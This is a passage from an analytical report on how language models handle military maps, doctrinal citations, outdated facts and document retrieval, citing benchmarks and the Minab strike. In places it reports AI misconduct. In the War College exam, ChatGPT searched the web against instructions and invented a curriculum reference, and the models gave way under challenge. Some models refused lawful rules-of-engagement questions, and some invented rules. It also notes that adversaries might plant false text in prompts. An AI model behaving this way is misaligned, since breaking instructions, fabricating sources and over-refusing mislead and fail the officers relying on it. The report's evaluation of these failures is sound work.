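Many current models accept images, so a staff officer can give one the map itself. Venkatanarayanan and Isaac (2026), in *MapReason-OSM*, tested seven models on street maps of ten American city centres. They marked the start, the goal and the important junctions with labelled dots, told the models that distance meant road distance, and checked each answer against a hidden model of the street network. The two strongest models did very well on some tasks and badly on others:

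| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two places with the same name by their position, such as across the river from a marked zone | 100% | 100% |
| Give a permitted route through a required point | 98% | 98% |
| Reroute around a closed street | 56% | 57% |
| Reroute around a closed street and a hazard zone | 50% | 59% |
| Pick the point with the least total road distance to several others | 20% | 17% |

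The perfect scores in the top row suggest that a clear, labelled map nearly eliminates confusion over repeated names and river banks. The failures occur when a model has to compare distances along roads or avoid an obstacle. The hazard-zone results in the fourth row would worry an army engineer if the zone were a minefield.

The 20% and 17% in the last row are no better than guessing, but the test is deliberately hard because Venkatanarayanan and Isaac discarded every case in which the point nearest in a straight line was also the right answer. On an ordinary map the nearest point in a straight line is often the right answer, so the models would probably score higher there. Both models were also inconsistent, giving matching answers on a wide view and a close-up of the same place only a little over 70% of the time, though both views showed all the markers needed to answer.

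Results are worse on maps without marked junctions. *CartoMapQA* (Ung, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models for the shortest drive between two markers, as a list of turns and street names. The best, OpenAI's o3, found it in 33% of cases, and only 37% of its routes connected the two markers at all. Possible reasons for the gap between o3's 33% and the 98% in the table are that GPT-5.5 is newer, that a permitted route need not be the shortest, and that with labelled dots a model doesn't have to work out where the streets meet.

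Ung and colleagues found that the models rarely invented features when asked to list those on a map. Most errors came from misreading labels or confusing similar features, such as a restaurant and a fast-food outlet. On a military map, a similar error would be reporting a footbridge as a road bridge. In *MapVerse* (2026), which uses maps from many real sources, Gemini 2.5 answered 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 36% of those that required it to name a single feature. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the 80% figure overstates the model's ability to read maps.

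### Staff exercises

The US Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership saw similar weaknesses in Scale AI's Donovan, a planning tool it used in a week-long secret-level war game in late May 2025. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan's movement times were guesses rather than calculations. Donovan also lacked geospatial reasoning, which made it even less reliable for movement tables, the schedules of when each unit uses which road. The licence contract did not provide for fixing such faults, so Donovan's performance did not improve.

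Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, repeat the finding in a sentence, adding that the college had worked with theater army staff officers, who plan the Army's part in operations across a whole region. Both articles cite the same original study, *Centaur in Training* (2025), an issue paper by William Barry and Blair Wilcox on a war game with US Army North. Wilcox is an author of all three publications, so they are one observation of one system. Neither article gives an example of a wrong distance or counts the errors. In a July game at the college, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the finding is weak evidence about the models available now.

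Colonel Ryan Bell, whose brigade took AI tools to Fort Polk in April 2026, told reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the problem in *Mil-SCORE*, using military documents. Experts wrote questions about a training scenario consisting of an operation order, its maps and data on unit locations. Four models, which could open the files with software tools, answered 60 of the questions. GPT-4o got 58% right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 52%, Claude Haiku 4.5 27% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 22%.

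The ranking depends heavily on the rules of the test. Each model had ten steps to find an answer, and models that described their planned actions at length often ran out, so a model could fail without misreading any map. The results by difficulty are more informative. GPT-4o scored 40% on the 20 easiest questions, which needed one look at one source, but 75% on the 20 hardest, which combined several. Palnitkar and colleagues explain that the easy questions led models to answer from prior knowledge without opening the files. That habit is especially dangerous with an operation order, because its boundaries and unit positions do not appear in the training text.

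### Overlays, waypoints and map tools

One remedy is to simplify the geography before the model sees it. Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, working at the University of Southern California with the Army's Command and General Staff College. Their aim was to automate part of the writing of a corps order for exercises. A central GPT-4o agent queried several helper agents, each with one kind of information, such as the units' tasks or the terrain.

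The team first described the map to the model in words, but the model misread the layout, confused directions and failed to connect terrain with movement. Full map images also worked badly because they included too much irrelevant detail, so the team wrote software that drew a simplified overlay for each question, showing only the relevant units, objectives, obstacles and corridors.

The software also turned the map into a graph of waypoints joined by possible movements. It offered several routes between two points, and the model chose one by looking at the overlay. The software then marked points along the route, and the model estimated how far the unit would have travelled by a given day. Restricting the model to routes on the graph should prevent it from inventing a road, but it can still misjudge the unit's progress.

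Hans and colleagues say that experts can easily check the predicted positions, but they report no such check. They do not say how many predictions they made or measure how far these fell from the correct positions. They call their worked example "simulated". For the written order, they print one generated passage beside a human expert's version. This evidence is a demonstration, although they refer to accuracy in their abstract.

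The two passages put the divisions in different places. From west to east, the exercise's main phase lines are APPLE, BANANA, CHERRY, DATE, FIG and GRAPE. In the expert's version, the British 3rd Division attacks from BANANA to DATE and seizes an objective. In the generated passage, it moves farther east to attack positions along FIG, with no mention of fighting on the way. The generated passage also has the neighbouring 25th Infantry Division halt west of APPLE, the line from which the corps launches its main attack in the expert's version. This leaves four phase lines between the two divisions. In the expert's version, FIG is also the near edge of the area assigned to long-range artillery and air attacks during the final assault. These differences do not necessarily make the generated plan wrong, and Hans and colleagues do not discuss them.

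Students at the staff college used a simpler aid in a war game on 12 November 2025. They drew a grid of letters and numbers over the map and began each line of their plan with the phase, grid square, unit, task and purpose. The AI agent returned updated positions on the grid after each turn, and the officers spent 60 to 90 seconds checking its report. The participants' account in Small Wars Journal, *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, calls the grid essential, but they did not compare results with and without it or count misplaced units.

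Better evidence for outside software comes from English town planning. Councils publish notices that restrict building in certain areas, and Degen, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Map*, asked models to turn each notice and its printed map into a boundary with real coordinates. A staff does much the same when it turns a written order into a map overlay. The researchers compared four models working alone with a system that combined Gemini 3 Flash with map software, using the same 40 notices:

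| Method | Median distance from the true centre | Boundaries that overlapped the true area at all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 1,131 m | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 920 m | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 490 m | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro alone | 386 m | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with map software | 6.7 m | 85% |

In the combined system, the model read the place names, postcodes and grid references in the notice and looked them up in a gazetteer, an official index of place names. Separate software then aligned the printed map with the national map, traced the boundary and calculated the coordinates. The system also compared the scale and road names at the proposed location with those in the notice. If they matched poorly, it could search again with a different clue, since a postcode might belong to the council's office and not the restricted area.

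Gemini 3 Flash was one of the weaker models on its own, so the software accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The software had advantages that a staff may lack, including detailed national maps and a component trained on similar planning maps. Even so, 15% of its boundaries missed the true area completely. The median of 6.7 metres does not reflect these failures, so an officer would still need to plot every boundary before issuing it.

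## Doctrine: invented citations, rules and terms

A citation, like a grid reference, points to a location, and a model can write one in the correct format that points to nothing. The Kelmer paragraph, for example, orders engineers to clear the bridge under ATP 3-90.4. That number should belong to a real manual, and the manual should contain what the order relies on.

### How armies number their publications

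The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer*, which explains what doctrine is for, shows how Army doctrine is cited. It is Army Doctrine Publication (ADP) 1-01, dated 31 July 2019, and it replaced an edition of September 2014. Each paragraph has a chapter number and a running number, so "ADP 1-01, paragraph 1-5" leads to the Army's definition of doctrine. A citation needs the edition as well as the publication and paragraph, because a new edition can move or delete a paragraph.

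The primer separates doctrine, which covers the conduct of operations, from regulations, which cover Army administration, and technical manuals, which cover equipment. Breaking some Army rules carries penalties. Doctrine is authoritative but leaves room for judgement, so the phrase "doctrine requires" in a draft may be wrong even if the cited paragraph exists.

The Marine Corps numbers its orders by subject. In MCO 1610.7B, "MCO" stands for Marine Corps Order, 1610.7 is the number for performance evaluation, and B marks the second revision.

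### Why models know the form better than the text

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured which parts of a reference a model learns first. He asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and told it to leave blank any detail it was unsure of. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. Accuracy rose with the paper's citation count, and above about 1,200 citations the model reproduced references almost word for word.

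The model learned titles and first authors most quickly. It needed far more repetition to learn journal names, volumes and page numbers, and it barely learned years. The citations it invented often consisted of real parts. When asked about a marketing technique, for example, it produced an article that combined the names of two real researchers, the start of a real title and a real journal.

If military publications follow the same pattern, a model will learn the number and title of a famous field manual long before it learns which paragraph contains a given rule, because thousands of pages repeat the number and title. This is an inference from computer science papers, and a test on field manuals could give a different result.

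A guessed paragraph number, like a guessed battalion name, can exist and still be the wrong one. Suppose chapter 3 of a manual has 60 paragraphs and a model picks any number from 3-1 to 3-75. Fifteen of those numbers don't exist, and an officer who opens the manual will see that immediately. Another 59 belong to real paragraphs about something else, so the officer has to read the cited paragraph to find the error.

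Researchers have measured invented references mainly in academic writing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises an early study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. It also cites work suggesting that invented references, like other factual errors, are more common on rare or specialised subjects, which include much of military doctrine.

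Newer models still hallucinate references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 test of 13 models, which hallucinated between 14% and 95% of their references, depending on the model. One model's rate is therefore a poor guide to another's.

Readers cannot tell whether a reference is real by how it looks. Walters and Wilder found web links in 18% of the invented references but only 5% of the real ones, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

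### Kinds of citation failure

The examples in this table are made up, apart from the manual ATP 3-90.4 itself.

| Failure | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication that does not exist | "ATP 3-90.47" | Searching the index of publications |
| Real publication, invented paragraph | "ATP 3-90.4, paragraph 19-3" | Opening the manual at that paragraph |
| Text credited to the wrong publication | A sentence from an artillery manual, cited to ATP 3-90.4 | Searching the cited manual for the sentence |
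| Wrong issuing authority | "The Commandant directs", for a rule the Secretary of the Navy made | Checking who issued the rule |
| Invented rule | "ATP 3-90.4 forbids crossing at night" | Reading what the manual says about crossings |
| Doctrinal term in its civilian sense | "Main effort", meaning the hardest job | Comparing the sentence with the official definition |

A training course called Expert-Driven Development gives Marines a longer list of ten error patterns. According to its *Project Origin*, Staff Sergeant Jesse C. Morgan, an Arabic linguist and software developer at the Marine Corps Detachment in Monterey, created the course. It is open source, accepts outside contributions, and does not have the authority of a Marine Corps order. The list includes no counts or documented cases, so it is useful for classifying errors but does not show how common each one is.

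In two of the ten patterns, the model invents a whole order or a paragraph in a real order. In two others, the citation leads to the wrong text because the model credits one order with another's wording or gives the wrong year for an administrative message, whose numbers restart each January. In three more, the model confuses the kind of rule or who made it. For example, it may cite a Marine Corps order for a policy that the Secretary of the Navy issued for both the Navy and the Marine Corps. The last three are outdated facts, in which the model relies on superseded orders, revisions or chapters.

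Citing the wrong authority can matter as much as getting the text wrong. A lieutenant colonel can make policy for a battalion but cannot overrule a Marine Corps order, so a document that relies on battalion policy to override such an order is wrong even if every quotation in it is accurate.

Some of the course's own examples do not match official records. In its main example, a model cites paragraph 4.2.3 of "MCO P1610.7G", which the course presents as a real order with no such paragraph. But no revision G followed revision F. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Performance Evaluation System* (2015) cancelled P1610.7F and took the plain number 1610.7. Revisions A and B followed in 2018 and 2023, and *MCPEL*, the Corps' online publications library, lists B as current. The 2015 order also numbers its paragraphs 1, 2 and 3 within each chapter, with letters below them, so "4.2.3" does not fit its numbering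 format.

The same thing happens in the course's warning about wrong revision letters, which describes a model that cites revision K of the order on leaving the service when revision M is current. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Separation and Retirement Manual* (2013) replaced revision F with an order that had no letter, and the current version, the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCO 1900.16 W/CH-3* (2025), also has none. The letters in the warning may be placeholders, or a model may have supplied them, but either way they look right to anyone who does not check the library.

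Official writers also make small citation errors. The U.S. Marine Corps message *Revision of MCO 1610.7 Performance Evaluation System* (2023), which announced revision B, uses both "MCO P1610.7A" and "MCO 1610.7A" for the previous order. A model trained on such messages learns both forms.

### What the Army's doctrine writers find

The Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, writes the manuals that the rest of the Army cites. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of its authors, says in Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* that the hallucination he and his colleagues see most often is an invented source. He gives the example of a 1994 article by a "Colonel Jones" in Military Review, an Army professional journal. His staff looked for the article and found that it did not exist.

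The invented Military Review article closely resembles the fabricated references that Walters and Wilder found, which also paired real journal names with articles that nobody had written. A colonel with a common surname is a likely author for the journal, and few readers would expect to remember an issue from 1994.

McMahan gave an impression rather than a count, and it could overstate how common invented sources are for two reasons. Invented sources are easy to catch because a search for the article finds nothing, whereas a search for a real manual cited for the wrong idea still finds the manual. The writers also often want a historical example to illustrate a tactic, which can lead a model to cite obscure articles. A battalion staff that mostly cites a dozen current manuals might see more invented paragraphs.

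The directorate uses AI mainly to help with reading and editing. McMahan asks it to rewrite a passage at a twelfth-grade reading level, or gives it 10 to 30 reports and asks what they have in common. He may then have it search the Army's tactical manuals for matching ideas, and he takes the resulting language to experts. The writers began with CamoGPT, an Army chatbot then the only one with access to sensitive unclassified material, and have since moved to the commercial models on GenAI.mil.

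*Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026), the Army's own account, also describes a tool that searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a task that could once take days. The writers use models to help them start drafts as well. In one case they kept only one sentence of the three paragraphs a model produced, which McMahan called powerful and useful.

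Every writer receives basic training in AI. The directorate also plans to have one expert, called a "master gunner", in each division, and is working with industry on a tool built for doctrine writing.

In Stenson's account, the Army concedes that models invent facts and confuse their sources, and that these are critical flaws in doctrine work. Stenson describes a test question that a model based on an outdated manual. The error was discovered only because the officer writing the test knew the subject. Richard Creed, the directorate's director, requires people to review every line a model produces.

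DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* noted that the Army had not identified the data behind its AI tools. Creed told Task & Purpose that the databases include weekly reports from experts who follow the war in Ukraine, and McMahan uses data from exercises. Neither account gives an error rate for any of the tools.

A false statement is harder to correct in a published manual than in an order. An officer who doubts a draft order checks it against the manual, and if the manual contains the same invented rule, the check will confirm the error. A model that later searches the manuals will also find the rule there, with a genuine publication number.

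### Invented rules and misused terms

A model can attach a real citation to an invented rule. A draft might cite a real paragraph of ATP 3-90.4 for a ban on crossing bridges at night, and a reviewer would have to read the paragraph to find that it contains no such ban. A model can also turn advice into an obligation by replacing the manual's "should" with "must".

A model could also misuse words that have a special military meaning, such as "main effort." When a U.S. Army commander changes the main effort, most priorities, including artillery support and supplies, change with it. The Army relies on soldiers knowing this so that commanders need not spell out every change. If a model used the term in its everyday sense, for whichever task takes the most work, its draft could send shells and fuel to the wrong unit. The captains at Fort Polk, the doctrine writers and the War College's examiners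 do not mention any such case, so the danger is plausible but undocumented.

Johns, Jin and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2026) tested models on rules of this kind in *ARMOR 2025*. They took clauses from three texts: the Defense Department's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training text on the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), and the department's 1993 ethics regulation, with amendments up to 2011. They call all three doctrine, though by the Army primer's definition a regulation is not doctrine.

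The team gave the exact wording of each clause to Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which wrote equal shares of the questions. Each question had three answers and one source. People checked that the clause supported the right answer and ruled out the others. After the team removed near-duplicates and disputed questions, 519 of the original 545 remained, in 12 categories such as civilians on the battlefield and accurate reporting.

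One sample question concerns proportionality in self-defence. The correct answer allows force to exceed the attack in means and intensity, as long as its nature, duration and scope do not go beyond what is needed. A reader relying on the everyday meaning of the word would instead choose the answer that force must be strictly equal to the attack. Another sample question asks about an attack expected to kill 15 civilians, where the test is whether the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers call both rules proportionality, so a model has to identify which one applies.

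The scores were high. Johns and colleagues say that they tested 21 models but list results for 20, from which this table takes a selection:

| Model | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 95.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.3% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 82.4% | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.1% | 0% |

Guessing would score 33%. A score of 95.4% means about 24 wrong answers out of 519, and in each one the model endorsed a rule that the source does not contain. Models did worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. The team included many small models because they could run on equipment in the field, and none of the 20 models is among the strongest of late 2026.

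Six models refused some of the questions, though every question has a lawful answer. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some refusals, and questions about neutral states triggered others. The team counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so a badly formatted answer would also count. They report that DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories but list only seven refusals, which is inconsistent because each question belongs to one category.

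Johns and colleagues also write that some models invent rules or constraints when asked to justify an action. This is the finding most relevant to staff work, but they give no count, example or model name to support it. It could not have come from the main test, in which models only pick A, B or C. That test's scores therefore measure whether models recognise a rule, which the SALUTE results suggest is easier than supplying one.

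### The War College examination

Candidates in the US Army War College's oral examination must supply the content of their answers themselves. The students, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, answer three questions drawn from a list of 12 and then defend their answers. In February and March 2026, Boyce and colleagues had three panels of the college's teachers examine ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 by voice. The models had none of the college's readings. The panels asked each model two or three of the official questions and improvised follow-ups.

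All four passed. The grades below are averages on the college's scale, which runs up to 4.33:

| Model | Average grade | Factual errors the examiners noted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 (A) | None reported |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 (B+) | Described an outdated system for buying equipment as current; made up a reference to the college's curriculum |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 (B+) | None reported |
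| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 (B+) | Gave the wrong name for the Joint Operating Concept |

ChatGPT's made-up reference is the spoken equivalent of the Colonel Jones article. It cited course materials after the examiners had told it that it had no access to them. It also searched the internet several times against instructions, so its answers did not come only from memory. Gemini's error resembles naming the wrong issuing authority. It answered "multidomain operations", an Army concept, when the examiners wanted the Joint Warfighting Concept, which covers all the services. When examiners asked about credentials, Claude refused to claim military service.

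The result is compatible with the doctrine writers' experience, because the examination does not grade accuracy separately. Its three grades are for integrating course ideas, strategic thinking and communication, so a candidate can invent a reference and still earn a B+. The examiners may also have missed errors, which could explain the empty cells in the table. ChatGPT got through three questions in less than 20 minutes, and one examiner could barely take notes at that speed. There were only eight examiners, and they all knew that they were grading machines.

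Boyce and colleagues report that all four models also tended to yield instead of defending a position when examiners challenged them, and they note that students under pressure can do the same. Claude accepted one correction with "Of course. You're right." If a staff officer asks whether a cited paragraph really exists and the model withdraws the citation, that is weak evidence that it was false, because the model may withdraw a correct reference as readily as an invented one.

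## Outdated facts

An outdated fact was once true, so searching for it turns up documents that confirm it. The same search would expose an invented reference. Suppose an air strike has cut the Kelmer bridge's load limit from 80 tonnes to 30, and six documents on the battalion's shared drive mention the limit, five of them written before the strike. A reviewer who opens one at random has a five in six chance of finding the old figure. One who opens two still has a two in three chance of finding it both times, and will then be more confident in the wrong figure.

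In both the War College examination and the Army test question based on an old manual, people who already knew the subject caught the outdated fact.

Old facts can enter a draft from three places:

| Where the old fact is | Example | Why an ordinary check misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training text | The Army's former concept of operations | Many older articles and manuals agree with it |
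| The documents the model searches | A superseded edition of a manual | The publication and the paragraph both exist |
| The authoritative database | A building that has changed its use | Officers check other documents against this database |

### The training cutoff

A model's training teaches it nothing about events after its cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting training text. Whether that matters depends on how fast a fact changes. The range of a TOW missile changes only when the Army buys a new version, but a division gets a new commander every couple of years, and the amount of fuel in a battalion's tanks changes by the hour.

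Models also give outdated answers about changes that happened before the cutoff, such as the change in the Army's main doctrine. From October 2011 the Army's operational concept, its basic idea of how it fights, was "unified land operations". In October 2022 a new edition of its operations field manual, FM 3-0, replaced this with "multidomain operations", which combines action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The March 2025 edition kept multidomain operations.

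The training text of a model with a cutoff at the end of June 2023 covers 132 months of the old concept and nine of the new one. If people wrote about Army operations at a steady rate, about 94% of that text dates from the old concept's time. The estimate is crude, because writers discussed multidomain operations for years before the Army adopted the concept, but it shows why a model trained on text about a change can still answer with the old fact. The same model has no information about the 2025 edition, so if an officer asks for the date of the current FM 3-0, it will probably answer October 2022.

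*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases where a model has learned both the older and the newer fact. The researchers tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, and kept only questions on which a model could produce the newer fact but gave the older one by default. When they put a date in front of the question, the models gave the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. A staff could do the same by starting each prompt with the date, but 19–39% of such answers would still be wrong, and a date cannot help a model give a fact from after its training cutoff.

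Multiple-choice tests can hide the problem. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark, evolveQA, whose questions came from time-stamped reports on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and reports from the World Health Organization. Models' accuracy fell by 6% to 31% on facts that had changed. Models that picked the current answer from a list often gave the outdated one when they had to write the answer themselves. The SALUTE tests showed a similar gap.

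An evaluator also needs to separate outdated answers from invented ones. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a method, using 3,511 questions about positions that pass from one holder to another. A fact has "drifted" if the right answer on the model's cutoff date differs from the right answer in April 2026. The researchers compared each answer with a dated list of holders from Wikidata, a public database. If the question were who commands a division, the method would sort answers into the current commander, a former commander and someone who never held the post. Only the last would be a fabrication, assuming the list is complete.

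### Superseded editions

A staff can get round the cutoff by letting the model search a collection of documents before it answers. This helps only if the documents it retrieves are current. Suppose the collection holds the 2017, 2022 and 2025 editions of FM 3-0, and a search for "operational concept" returns the passage from 2017. The draft will then cite a real manual, paragraph and sentence, and each will pass a check against the file the model used.

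Models generally follow the text in their prompts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), researchers gave five models a single passage that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Four of the five followed the passage in 97–100% of cases when they were least certain of the learned fact, and in 94–99% when they were most certain. Newer text in the prompt therefore usually overrides an outdated memory. Older text should override a correct memory just as easily, so a model that has learned the 2022 concept will probably use the 2017 one if its prompt contains only the 2017 passage.

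Even an irrelevant passage can lead a model to disregard what it has learned. The same paper cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models did so in over 60% of cases when a passage preceded the question, whether or not the passage was relevant.

These percentages come from short, tidy prompts, and a staff's prompts may hold a hundred pages. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that the wording of a question, or unrelated prose beside it, could substantially change how much a model relied on memory. The later stages of training increased that reliance in some model families and reduced it in others, so a staff that changes models cannot assume that the new one will treat its documents as the old one did. The paper also notes that a model should not always trust its prompt over its memory, because an adversary may have planted false text there. This is a particular risk for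 an intelligence section that feeds captured documents or enemy broadcasts to a model.

When a collection holds several editions, the model may also receive two of them at once and, like the WARBENCH models, use one and ignore the other. In a 2025 test described in *Time Present and Time Past*, all 15 models struggled to notice when a passage came from the wrong period for the question. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) used real events from 2024 and 2025 to test models with cutoffs before 2024. Existing ways of updating a model, including document search, struggled to keep its account of a changing situation coherent. The researchers propose a search method that links events in chronological order.

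None of this research used military publications. *Time Present and Time Past* notes that earlier tests left out legal and regulatory documents and formal amendments. Armies change many of their rules through such amendments. The Marine Corps' order on leaving the service, for instance, has "W/CH-3" in its title because it incorporates its third change. If a collection stores an order and its changes as separate files, a search can return the original paragraph with no sign that a later change rewrote it.

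The Army's doctrine writers search old texts for historical examples, so they would lose material they use if every old edition were deleted to remove the danger of outdated answers. A collection used for both historical examples and current rules has to mark each file with its date and status, so that a search for a current rule can exclude outdated editions.

### When the official record is out of date

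Checking a draft against the authoritative source fails if nobody has updated that source. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found the same fault in the answer keys of five widely used tests of AI models' factual knowledge. Among questions whose answers change over time, between 24% and 64% of the keys no longer matched the facts. Scoring against these keys marked modern models' up-to-date answers wrong in more than 20% of cases. A staff that corrects drafts against a stale database will likewise turn some true statements into false ones.

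A US strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, appears to have resulted from an outdated record. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission gave the same total and attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles.

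Outdated target data was very probably a main cause of the strike on the school. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a US military investigation's preliminary finding that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated data might be to blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which a US official and another person confirmed that the military's first inquiry pointed to a US strike, probably after an intelligence error. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016.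 The school also had its own website.

The military had at least two chances to correct the record. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the note never reached commanders because the tool had no link to the official target database. That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Reviewers looked at the building several times without updating the entry. Kaine (2026), a US senator, raised the analyst's concern in a July letter to the defense secretary.

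The other chance came just before the war. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings to produce targets quickly. The warnings appeared in the software that officers use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Such a warning gives only the age of an entry. The analyst's note would have shown commanders what had changed, but it was in a system they did not see.

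Newer images might not have been enough either. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old. If that and Amnesty's dates are both right, the wall was already there when the satellite took them, and someone still had to notice it and change the entry.

Most of this account relies on anonymous officials. Central Command received the investigators' findings in April, but a US official told CNN that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, and the report was still unpublished on 23 October. President Trump has said only that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible".

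### Whether AI had a part at Minab

The US military certainly used AI in the campaign, but AI's role in the strike on this building is unproven. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes how the building came to be struck.

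In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They thought the compound was on a list compiled over decades, while the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the internal review, later gave a different account, which EconoTimes summarises. They said military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. The sources said some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much, and the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made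 the final decision.

Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry, so Maven probably did pass the site on. In both accounts, the mistake began in human records. The entry was already wrong in 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed, and neither account describes a language model inventing or altering anything about the school. The case therefore supports only the conclusion that an authoritative record can be false for years. Software that copies such a record faithfully will repeat the error without hallucinating.

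Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The usefulness of such checks depends on which sources the software compares the intelligence with. A comparison with MIDB would have confirmed that the school was a military building, whereas Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

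## Giving the model the documents: what retrieval does to the error rate

Most official records are more reliable than the one behind the Minab strike, so a model that copies from them should make fewer mistakes than one that answers from memory. Most staff tools use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the prompt before the model answers. How much this helps depends on how often the search finds the right passage and what the model does when the search fails.

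### From publication to answer

Suppose a brigade has a standing instruction on bridges. Paragraph 12 forbids vehicles heavier than 50 tonnes from crossing a damaged bridge. Paragraph 13 lets them cross at walking pace if an engineer officer has inspected the bridge that day. A table gives the spacing for vehicles of each weight. An officer whose tanks weigh 65 tonnes asks whether they may cross the Kelmer bridge tonight.

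Long before anyone asked a question, the tool converted each publication in its collection, usually a PDF file, into plain text. This step damages tables most. A row that reads "over 50 tonnes: 30 metres" may come out as a string of numbers without headings, and the model may then give the truck distance for tanks. Page numbers and footers can also end up in the middle of sentences. Randolph, Michaleas and Ricke (2025) built a search tool for Air Force flying rules. In *Large language models for closed-library multi-document query, test generation, and evaluation*, they advise organisations to keep a text-only master copy of every publication, without headers, footers or page numbers.

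Photographs, diagrams and maps need separate treatment. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes two methods. Software can write a description of each picture and index the description, or convert pictures and text into a shared numerical form and search both together. With the first method, a search can find a diagram only by the details included in its description.

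The tool then cuts the text into passages, which can separate a rule from its exception. If paragraphs 12 and 13 fall into different passages and the search returns only paragraph 12, the model will answer that the tanks cannot cross. The citation will be real and the quotation exact, but the answer will be wrong if an engineer inspected the bridge this morning.

Longer passages keep rules together with their exceptions, but models can overlook parts of a long text. Randolph and colleagues asked models to write a test question about every sentence of a document. The models covered nearly everything in documents shorter than 1,000 characters (about 150 words). Average coverage fell below 20% for documents over 10,000 characters and below 10% for those over 20,000. In five of six documents, between 17% and 26% of the questions came from the first tenth of the text. The models were small, such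 as Mistral 7B, and current models handle long texts much better.

Passages can also be too short. When the team gave the model one sentence at a time, it produced 910 questions from a 105,000-character document. The chief instructor pilot of a fighter squadron reviewed 477 questions and found faults in 123. The team suspects that missing context caused several of the common faults, such as questions about one item in a list.

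Next, the tool built a keyword index, which lists the passages containing each word, and a meaning index. For the meaning index, a separate small model turns each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

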